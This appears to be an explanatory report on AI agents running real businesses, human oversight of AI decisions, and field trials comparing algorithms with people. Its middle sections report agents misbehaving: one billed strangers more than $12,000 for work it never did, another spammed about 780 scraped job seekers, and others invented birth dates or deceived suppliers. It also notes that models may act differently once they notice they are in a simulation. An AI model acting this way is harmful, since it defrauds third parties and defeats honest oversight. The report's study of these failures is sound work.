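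Three days is too short to judge whether a business is viable. A new firm often pays for advertising before it has customers, and few human founders would be in profit by the fourth day. The trial also couldn't measure repeat business or late complaints, and it took place during the Christmas shopping season, which affects demand for products such as calls from Santa.

The ranking is uncertain too. Claude's average loss was $113 larger than Astra's, but with five businesses each, the standard error of that gap is about $88, so it could easily be due to chance. One of Claude's businesses, which printed funeral programmes, accounted for half of its losses. Without it, the average would have been about $128. The gap between Astra and Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

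The trial gives better evidence about particular skills. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements, and Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. Claude's businesses spent roughly $1,710, so they would almost have broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. But the 4% figure probably includes established businesses that customers already trust, so a person starting from nothing might not have reached it either.

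These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish and which can be the largest expense. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on other things in 72 hours, and earned nothing. In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent had 24 hours to promote an existing phone app. The app gained five users but no new revenue, and the agent's balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

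### Poor business skills, gullibility and lack of authority

Some of the agents' failures came from poor business skills, such as ignoring an offer of $100 for a $15 product or buying thousands of rubber gloves. Better models and records help with these. For example, once Claudius could see what it had paid for an item, it was less likely to sell below cost. Such mistakes also tend to show up in the accounts, where an owner can find them.

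Gullibility is harder to detect because it causes no loss until somebody exploits it. By the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius dealt reliably well with honest customers, but people could still talk it into bad decisions. Months of profit therefore don't prove that an agent is safe from fraud. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to act more like a friend than a business. A refund agent needs little business skill, but its gullibility matters a great deal because every dishonest claimant has a reason to try to persuade it.

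In other cases the agent knew what to do but lacked, or believed it lacked, the authority to do it. Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules of MMM-Bench did not allow any. A company can often fix this by granting a permission or appointing someone to answer the agent's requests. Claudius had the opposite problem. It offered a job without the authority to do so, and giving it more authority would have made things worse.

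The worst conduct in these trials came from agents that nobody had tricked and that had the tools they needed. Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents to make as much money as possible. One, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done after email providers blocked it for sending too many messages. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs, which had put $300 at risk, cancelled the invoices immediately, but a real company might have faced fraud claims far larger than that sum. Spending caps don't prevent this kind of harm, because sending an invoice costs almost nothing.

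In a milder case, from MMM-Bench, Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one. Gemini was also the most independent of the three agents, doing tasks itself that the others passed to a person, so a company that chose an agent by how rarely it asked for help would have picked Gemini.

### Real trials compared with simulations

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the simulation includes hostile suppliers and other disruptions. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in MMM-Bench. These results are compatible because the simulated agent starts with a machine and has a year to improve, while the agent running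 a real business in MMM-Bench had to think of a product and find buyers within three days.

In a simulation, researchers can test every model under the same conditions, repeat the test, and detect misconduct without real victims. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices as a bargaining tactic, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. But models sometimes notice that they are in a simulation, according to ZenML's summary of Andon Labs' work, so they might treat real suppliers differently. Given the invoices that Qwen sent to real strangers, it would be unwise to assume that models would treat real suppliers better.

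A simulation also contains only what its designers thought to include. They would probably not think to add an illegal onion contract, or a barista who has to pay for the café's supplies. Such problems do arise in real trials, but nobody can rerun those trials under the same conditions. As a compromise, Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation and tests agents on the copy.

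The most obvious gap in the real trials is that no person ran the same business for comparison, so a loss could mean that the agent did its job badly or that the business was a poor idea. Giving a few people $1,000 each and the same 77 hours would have cost little. Most of the trials also followed a single business, and the office shops had unusual customers. Anthropic's employees know how language models work and enjoyed fooling the agent, so they probably tricked it more often than ordinary customers would. They were also a friendly, captive market, which would have helped sales.

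### How close agents are to human managers

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the vending machine at Anthropic's office did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted people could do much better. Anthropic argued after the first phase that AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, since an agent doesn't have to be perfect if it can compete with people at a lower cost in some cases. Andon Labs concluded from MMM-Bench that the leading models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

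Some evidence supports this. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. The agent Mona dealt with Swedish permits, and a clerk who worked for the agent Luna thought it a decent boss. The companies making this case have also published their agents' failures in detail, which makes their optimism more credible. However, Andon Labs now offers a platform for running companies with agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents can do this.

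Petersson's claim, however, is only about a vending machine, and even that test was lenient. *Fortune* described the agent as working with no human input, but Anthropic said that the agents in the second phase needed a great deal of human support, including rescue from awkward situations with customers. When Andon Labs moved to a shop and a café, where the agent had to attract the public and manage staff, both lost money. Newer models did no better at starting businesses from scratch. The evidence supports letting an agent handle the routine running of a small, established operation with people nearby to correct it, but it doesn't yet support handing over a whole business.

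The trials did not measure what a person would have achieved, so they do not show whether the agents met Anthropic's test of matching people at a lower cost. Suppose the café makes nine sales in a day at $8 each and spends all $72 on the model. That is still much less than a manager's daily wage, but the agent would be a poor choice if a person could have filled the café.

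## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

Companies often respond to unreliable AI by giving a person the power to override it. This safeguard depends on that person noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people a mixture of right and wrong AI advice and recording which advice they follow.

### Two rates that decide whether review pays

The cost rule for the refund desk assumed that reviewers get 2% of claims wrong. But a reviewer who sees the model's recommendation is unlikely to have a fixed error rate, because some of her mistakes will be the model's mistakes. Two other rates describe her work better. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that she overturns. If the model is wrong with probability p_m, the final decision is wrong with probability

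p_m × (1 − c) + (1 − p_m) × f.

If a review costs r and a wrong decision costs C, sending her the claim saves money only when

p_m > (f + r/C) / (c + f).

The table applies this to a $4 review and an $80 mistake.

| Catch rate | Review pays above this chance of model error, if f is 2% | If f is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| 60% | 11.3% | 14.1% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 26.5% |

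With a reviewer who catches 98% of errors and overturns 2% of right answers, the threshold is the original 7%. If she catches only 30% of errors, the retailer should send her only claims that the model has more than a 22% chance of getting wrong. A 30% catch rate is realistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted.

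### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice. A reviewer might refuse a refund because the model recommends it, even though the carrier's record shows the parcel never arrived. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm. A clerk who looks only at flagged claims will miss every forged receipt the model missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, notes that older automation caused both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring work. It also finds evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis.

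People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They often lose trust in a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than they are. This raises the false override rate, whereas automation bias lowers the catch rate. A company that only warns its reviewers to distrust the model may therefore reduce missed errors but increase false overrides.

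The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Results from such workers probably exaggerate how often a trained refund clerk would defer to a model.

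### People and AI together, compared with the better one alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

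The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One research team used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% | 69% |
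| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% right | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong about it. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, staff are worst at correcting a model that is more accurate than they are, and that greater accuracy is usually why a company adopts the model.

The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a refund reviewer does. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed a gain of 0.19, though this was not clearly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

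The test is demanding because choosing the better performer after seeing the results makes the baseline look slightly stronger than it would in a new trial, and because a company may not know beforehand which performer is better. The experiments are also old by the standards of AI, and most used simpler systems than today's language models, so the average of −0.23 is not a forecast. The pattern behind it may matter more now, because models outperform people on a growing number of tasks.

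*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most had given people little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with that feedback.

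| Conditions in the experiments | Combination compared with the better one alone (g) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 0.12 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 |

Only the third of these estimates is clearly different from zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The reanalysis makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that reviewers improve when they learn the outcomes of their cases. It is also a reason not to treat the earlier average as a fixed limit on what people can do.

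Longer experience can also make reviewers worse. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system. They divide the effect of AI help at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

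The immediate effect is what happens when someone first gets the help. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes. Suppose a recommendation raises refund reviewers' accuracy by four percentage points when they first see it. If habit then lowers their accuracy by six points over the next six months, they end up two points less accurate than reviewers who never had it. A one-week trial would have missed this. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which is how people perform when they lose the system after using it, compared with people who never had it. They propose measuring these effects by giving some people the help throughout, giving others none, and starting and stopping it at different times for the rest. A company with enough reviewers could do this when it introduces a new model.

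### Three recent trials

In the largest of these trials, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers randomly varied, among other things, whether participants who spotted a mistake also had to enter the correct figure, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

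Participants who had to supply the correction accepted more wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a participant's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much. The participants were online workers, so experienced staff might behave differently. But in many offices, as in the experiment, overriding a recommendation takes more effort than approving it, because approval takes one click and an override requires a form.

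*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier trials, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and performance in practice rounds.

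Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. This suggests that some reviewers can use information about a model's reliability. The researchers think that military training explains the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. For example, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

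The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice on about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably inflated, because only about half the trials offered correct advice, and participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten pieces of it. The count seems to include trials in which participants had already given the right answer and kept it.

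Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran the third trial in the admissions office of a selective American university, where officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. If officers simply followed the score, an applicant's chances would depend on which model the researchers happened to pick.

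Among applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers mostly did not pass on arbitrary differences between the models. But their data can't rule out an effect of about one point, which would raise a typical applicant's chance by a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

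The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide, not a recommendation. Both probably helped them think independently. A refund clerk who sees "refuse" beside a claim and has two minutes to decide is much less able to do so. The trial also doesn't show that the officers caught errors, since admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. Officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result.

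### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look safe. He writes about government, but companies also cite human reviewers to defend their systems, and the law sometimes requires companies to have them. The argument has four premises.

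**Policies allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.** Green examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful". The claim that policies set this condition is well supported for government.

**People cannot reliably oversee AI decisions.** Green cites evidence that people follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. He also reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

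This is the premise most open to challenge. Lee and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova on staff who screened calls about child welfare. The staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The evidence shows that companies shouldn't assume oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight can't work.

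**Ineffective oversight makes people accept systems they should reject.** Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and needs to be good enough to do so if it does.

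His examples show officials using oversight to defend a system, but they can't show that the officials would have rejected the system without oversight. The officials might instead have automated the decision completely, or left it to people working without AI, who would have decided worse. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI usually did better than people alone.

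**Oversight moves the blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it.** After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, though he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green points out that oversight would shift blame this way even if reviewers were good at their job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn against giving overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose explicitly dividing the work so that one person corrects individual decisions, another watches for patterns and can have the system redesigned, and a third enforces the rules.

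Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm, and then obtain public approval. Few companies would seek public approval for a refund model, but the first two steps suit companies well. Green's argument is most convincing as a claim about the burden of proof. A company that relies on reviewers to make a system safe should have measured how many errors they catch.

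### Designs that help reviewers

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Green cites two experiments in which this improved results. It doesn't eliminate the bias, since everyone in the West Point study answered first and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. The retailer could limit the extra time by hiding the recommendation on only some of the claims. The reviewers' first answers would also show how accurate they are on their own, and whether they are more accurate than the model.

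AI can help reviewers by pointing them to evidence, not just giving a verdict. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for debt lawsuits in which the court may rule against a person who never responded. Reviewers had to check several requirements, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, and the tool cited passages in the documents. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the average time per requirement fell by more than 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors on one requirement about the balance owed.

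Breaking a decision into specific checks helps AI checkers too. Fox and colleagues found that AI models were poor at noticing when a medical note left something out. The models did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. At the refund desk, separate questions about delivery, the photograph and the purchase date would probably work better than asking whether the recommendation looks right.

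A third improvement is to give reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the refund model is wrong on 5% of claims, 1,000 claims picked at random contain about 50 errors. If the retailer can instead pick 1,000 claims with a 15% error rate, they contain 150. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would then correct 90 instead of 30 for the same $4,000.

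*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, also notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If an AI chooses the cases, reviewers won't see the errors it misses. When Fox and colleagues tested AI checkers in the usual way, the checkers flagged notes with missing facts no more often than perfect notes. The retailer should therefore also send reviewers a small random sample of the claims that the model classifies as safe.

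Reviewers also need time and authority to disagree. At a wage of $24 an hour, $4 pays for a ten-minute review. If a manager then sets a target of 30 claims an hour, reviewers have only two minutes per claim, and the manager can't expect them to catch the same share of errors. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that approving and overriding should take equal effort. For example, reviewers could be required to give a one-line reason for either.

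People who check AI decisions need the authority to stop the system quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours.

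These recommendations rest on limited evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. A company therefore needs to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

### Seeding known errors at the refund desk

A company can test its reviewers by slipping cases with known answers into their normal work. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how many the staff spot. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the assessor knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI monitors' alerts at leading AI companies.

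Suppose the retailer's reviewers see 1,000 referred claims a month, each with the model's recommendation. The retailer adds 100 old claims for which it knows the correct decision, with the names and dates changed. It attaches a wrong recommendation to 50 of them and a correct one to the other 50. The reviewers know that some claims are tests but not which ones, and the software blocks payment on the test claims.

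The reviewers correct 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 60%. They overturn two of the 50 right ones, a false override rate of 4%. Among the real claims, they correct 90 wrong recommendations. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the number of wrong recommendations was

90 / 0.6 = 150,

so they missed 60. They would also have wrongly overturned 4% of the 850 right recommendations, or 34. The table compares this with having no review and with the original assumption that reviewers get 2% of claims wrong.

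| | No review | Reviewers as assumed | Reviewers as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 150 | 20 | 94 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | $12,000 | $1,600 | $7,520 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $12,000 | $5,600 | $11,520 |

The retailer thought review was saving it $6,400 a month, but it actually saves $480, and reviewing the test claims costs $400. The retailer could refer only claims with a higher chance of error, or improve the review. If itemised checks and having reviewers decide first raised the catch rate to 80% and cut false overrides to 2%, the total cost would fall to $7,760.

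One month of testing gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 wrong recommendations, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The false override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Measuring the catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 wrong recommendations, or more than seven months at 50 a month. Comparing individual reviewers takes even longer. Continuous testing also shows whether reviewers become less careful as they get used to the model.

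The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted errors are, because reviewers will catch more of them if they are easier to spot than real ones. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection even when the errors are realistic, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The retailer should therefore copy mistakes the model has actually made and treat the measured catch rate as optimistic.

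Testing only the referred claims doesn't measure errors of omission, because reviewers never see the claims that the model decides alone. To measure them, the retailer can submit test claims as if they came from customers. Suppose it submits 200 invalid claims. The model refuses 120, pays 50 without referring them, and refers 30 with a recommendation to pay. The reviewers catch 18 of the 30. In total, 62 invalid claims get through, or 31%. Even with perfect reviewers, 50 would have got through, so this retailer would gain more by changing which claims it refers than by retraining its reviewers.

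## Company records and field trials comparing automated with human decisions

A retailer can plant test claims because it already knows the right answers, but for most real decisions a company learns the answer only if it approves the case. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. Researchers call this gap selective labels, and it can distort any comparison based on a company's own records.

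### How missing outcomes mislead

Suppose a lender's manager approved 500 of 1,000 loan applications, and a model run later on the same applications would also have approved 500. The two agree on 800 applications, so the manager alone approved 100 and the model alone would have approved another 100. A repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $5,000.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit |
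|---|---|---|---|
| 100 loans only the manager would make | 85 | 15 | $10,000 |
| 100 loans only the model would make, if the manager had no good reason to refuse them | 95 | 5 | $70,000 |
| The same 100 loans, if she had good reasons | 70 | 30 | −$80,000 |

The lender's records contain only the first row, so they are consistent with either of the other two. If the lender counts only disagreements with known outcomes, the manager looks better, having been right 85 times to the model's 15, even if the model's loans would have earned $60,000 more. If the lender instead assumes that the borrowers she refused would have repaid at the same rate as approved borrowers with the same scores, it might estimate 95 repayments. That estimate would favor the model even if the manager had refused those people because she had phoned their employers and learned that they were about to lose their jobs.

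The lender can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each application to the manager or the model and acting on the decision. The two groups of applicants are alike on average, so a consistent difference in profit per application comes from the difference between the manager's and the model's decisions. The lender can measure this without knowing what refused applicants would have done.

Companies can make a similar comparison without a new experiment by using differences between strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose applications reach two loan officers more or less by chance. Of every 100 applications, the strict officer approves 40, of which two default, and the lenient officer approves 60, of which six default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, his extra 20 loans include four defaults. This indicates that about 20% of the borderline applicants the strict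 officer refused would have defaulted.

The lender can also have the model remove the 20 riskiest of the lenient officer's 60 loans. If only one of the remaining 40 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer while approving the same number. But the lender can't learn anything from this comparison about the 40 applicants the lenient officer refused, and the comparison isn't valid if the two officers see different kinds of customers.

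### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The study predates language models, but many companies still give managers a recommendation they can ignore.

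The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Testing lengthened the average stay in the job by about 25%. Longer stays were valuable to the firms because workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

The researchers then examined 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant, and divided the total by the maximum possible. Suppose four green, four yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has hired the yellow over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring both reds would have produced the maximum of 16, so her exception rate is 3/16, or 19%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

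When managers overrode the hiring test more often, their hires left sooner. An override rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6% shorter stay. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired better workers.

Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by following applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. These later-hired greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and later-hired yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

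The records don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks the same as one who ignored the test. The result still held when the researchers used only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also checked whether managers were choosing faster workers who left sooner. Output figures, available for a quarter of hires, showed no sign of this, but the estimates were imprecise.

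The study supports questioning managers who override often, but it doesn't show that every override was a mistake. The managers rarely worked with the people they hired, and the jobs involved no teamwork. A manager choosing a colleague for complex work may have much more information that a test misses.

### Machine and human underwriting of car loans

The most direct field test of full automation comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports that the lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to one or the other with equal probability. About two million applications led to about 140,000 loans.

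The profit rate on the machine's loans was 2.7 percentage points higher than the human underwriters' 26.4%, a relative increase of 10.2%. The default rate on the machine's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

The underwriters' incentives explain part of the difference. The lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value and charged more for them. Human underwriters, competing with other lenders for loans, accepted unusually risky borrowers just below that threshold at low interest rates. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans. The lender might have closed some of this gap without automation by changing how it rewarded its underwriters.

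The 2025 published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Many companies automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to people. At this lender, that policy would have given people the loans they handled worst.

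Some of the extra profit came from higher interest rates rather than better predictions. After adjusting for differences between borrowers, cars and loans, the machine's rates were about 0.29 percentage points higher, which costs the borrower about $44 a year on a $15,000 balance. The profit figures are also averages per loan. A lender that earns 10% more on each loan but makes 10% fewer loans is no better off, so a company running such a trial should compare profit per application.

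### When loan officers improve on a model

The car lender compared people with a machine, but other studies test whether people can improve on a machine's recommendations. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues that predates today's language models, evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. They had either limited or rich information about the borrower, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, unlike the average result in laboratory experiments.

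Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. They did this best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Showing evaluators the reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. It also reduced wrongful refusals without adding many bad loans.

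Decisions got worse when officers overrode the model too often. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 loans wrong. If officers override 40 decisions and 30 of those overrides are right, they fix 30 errors and add 10, so the total falls to 30. If they override 200 and 45 are right, they fix 45 errors but add 155, so the total rises to 160.

People can also contribute information that the model lacks. LendingClub, an American lending platform, randomly picked some borrowers for verification, which led a person to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* found that this review raised interest rates on average, even among borrowers with identical credit profiles. The increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction. A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, but the researchers attribute the result to better screening.

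*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more "soft" information, knowledge that is hard to put into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The researchers had to estimate what the AI's recommendations would have earned, because the company had not simply followed them.

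An older randomised experiment supports the same conclusion. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders that relied on a machine's credit model and, according to Jansen and colleagues, found that human discretion improved somewhat on its recommendations. These results are compatible with the car lender's, because an underwriter who has the same data as the machine and wants to win the loan can add little, while an officer who has visited the business may have information that isn't in the machine's data.

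### AI interviews with human hiring decisions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a language model that interviewed job applicants by voice. A recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines randomly gave applicants a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer. The firm therefore automated information gathering but did not delegate the hiring decision.

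*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that the firm received 70,884 applications and randomised 67,056 of them. The direct comparison between human and AI interviewers included 53,660 of the randomised applications.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% (12% higher) |
| Applicants who started the job | | 18% higher |
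| Applicants who started and stayed at least a month | | 17% higher |

The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Transcripts suggest that it helped by covering more of the required topics. Recruiters also gave higher scores to applicants the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves, so they may have been more generous to the AI's candidates. Generosity is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have made the extra hires less likely to stay, and the number of people who stayed for a month rose slightly more than the number of offers. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

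When given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer. But 5% of those it interviewed ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and it had technical problems in 7% of interviews. The results come from one recruitment firm and one type of job, and a month is a short time to judge whether someone was a good hire.

*Better Together* (2025) found that when recruiters could read an AI's reports on interviews it had conducted, they picked candidates with weaker résumés but stronger skills as rated by the AI. This shows that the reports influenced recruiters, but it is weaker evidence that their choices improved, because the same AI rated the skills and wrote the reports. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed the interview, and they may have been unusually keen on the job.

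Without random assignment, even very large sets of records are weaker evidence of cause. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at a public employment service. Overall results looked equal between groups but hid differences by age and salary. The records lacked candidates' qualifications and employers' later decisions, so the audit couldn't show whether the differences came from the software, the staff or the data.

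### Prices that profit the firm and harm its customers

A company's records show its own results, such as a lender's profit or an employer's staff turnover, but often omit losses to other people. Suppose a petrol station sells 10,000 litres a day and new software lets it charge two cents more per litre without losing customers. Drivers would pay an extra $200 a day, which the station's accounts would record only as a gain.

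Assad and other economists reported in 2024 that profit margins rose at German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software if they had nearby competitors, but not if they had none. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasting alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. The stations had chosen whether to adopt the software, so this evidence is less direct than evidence from a randomised trial.

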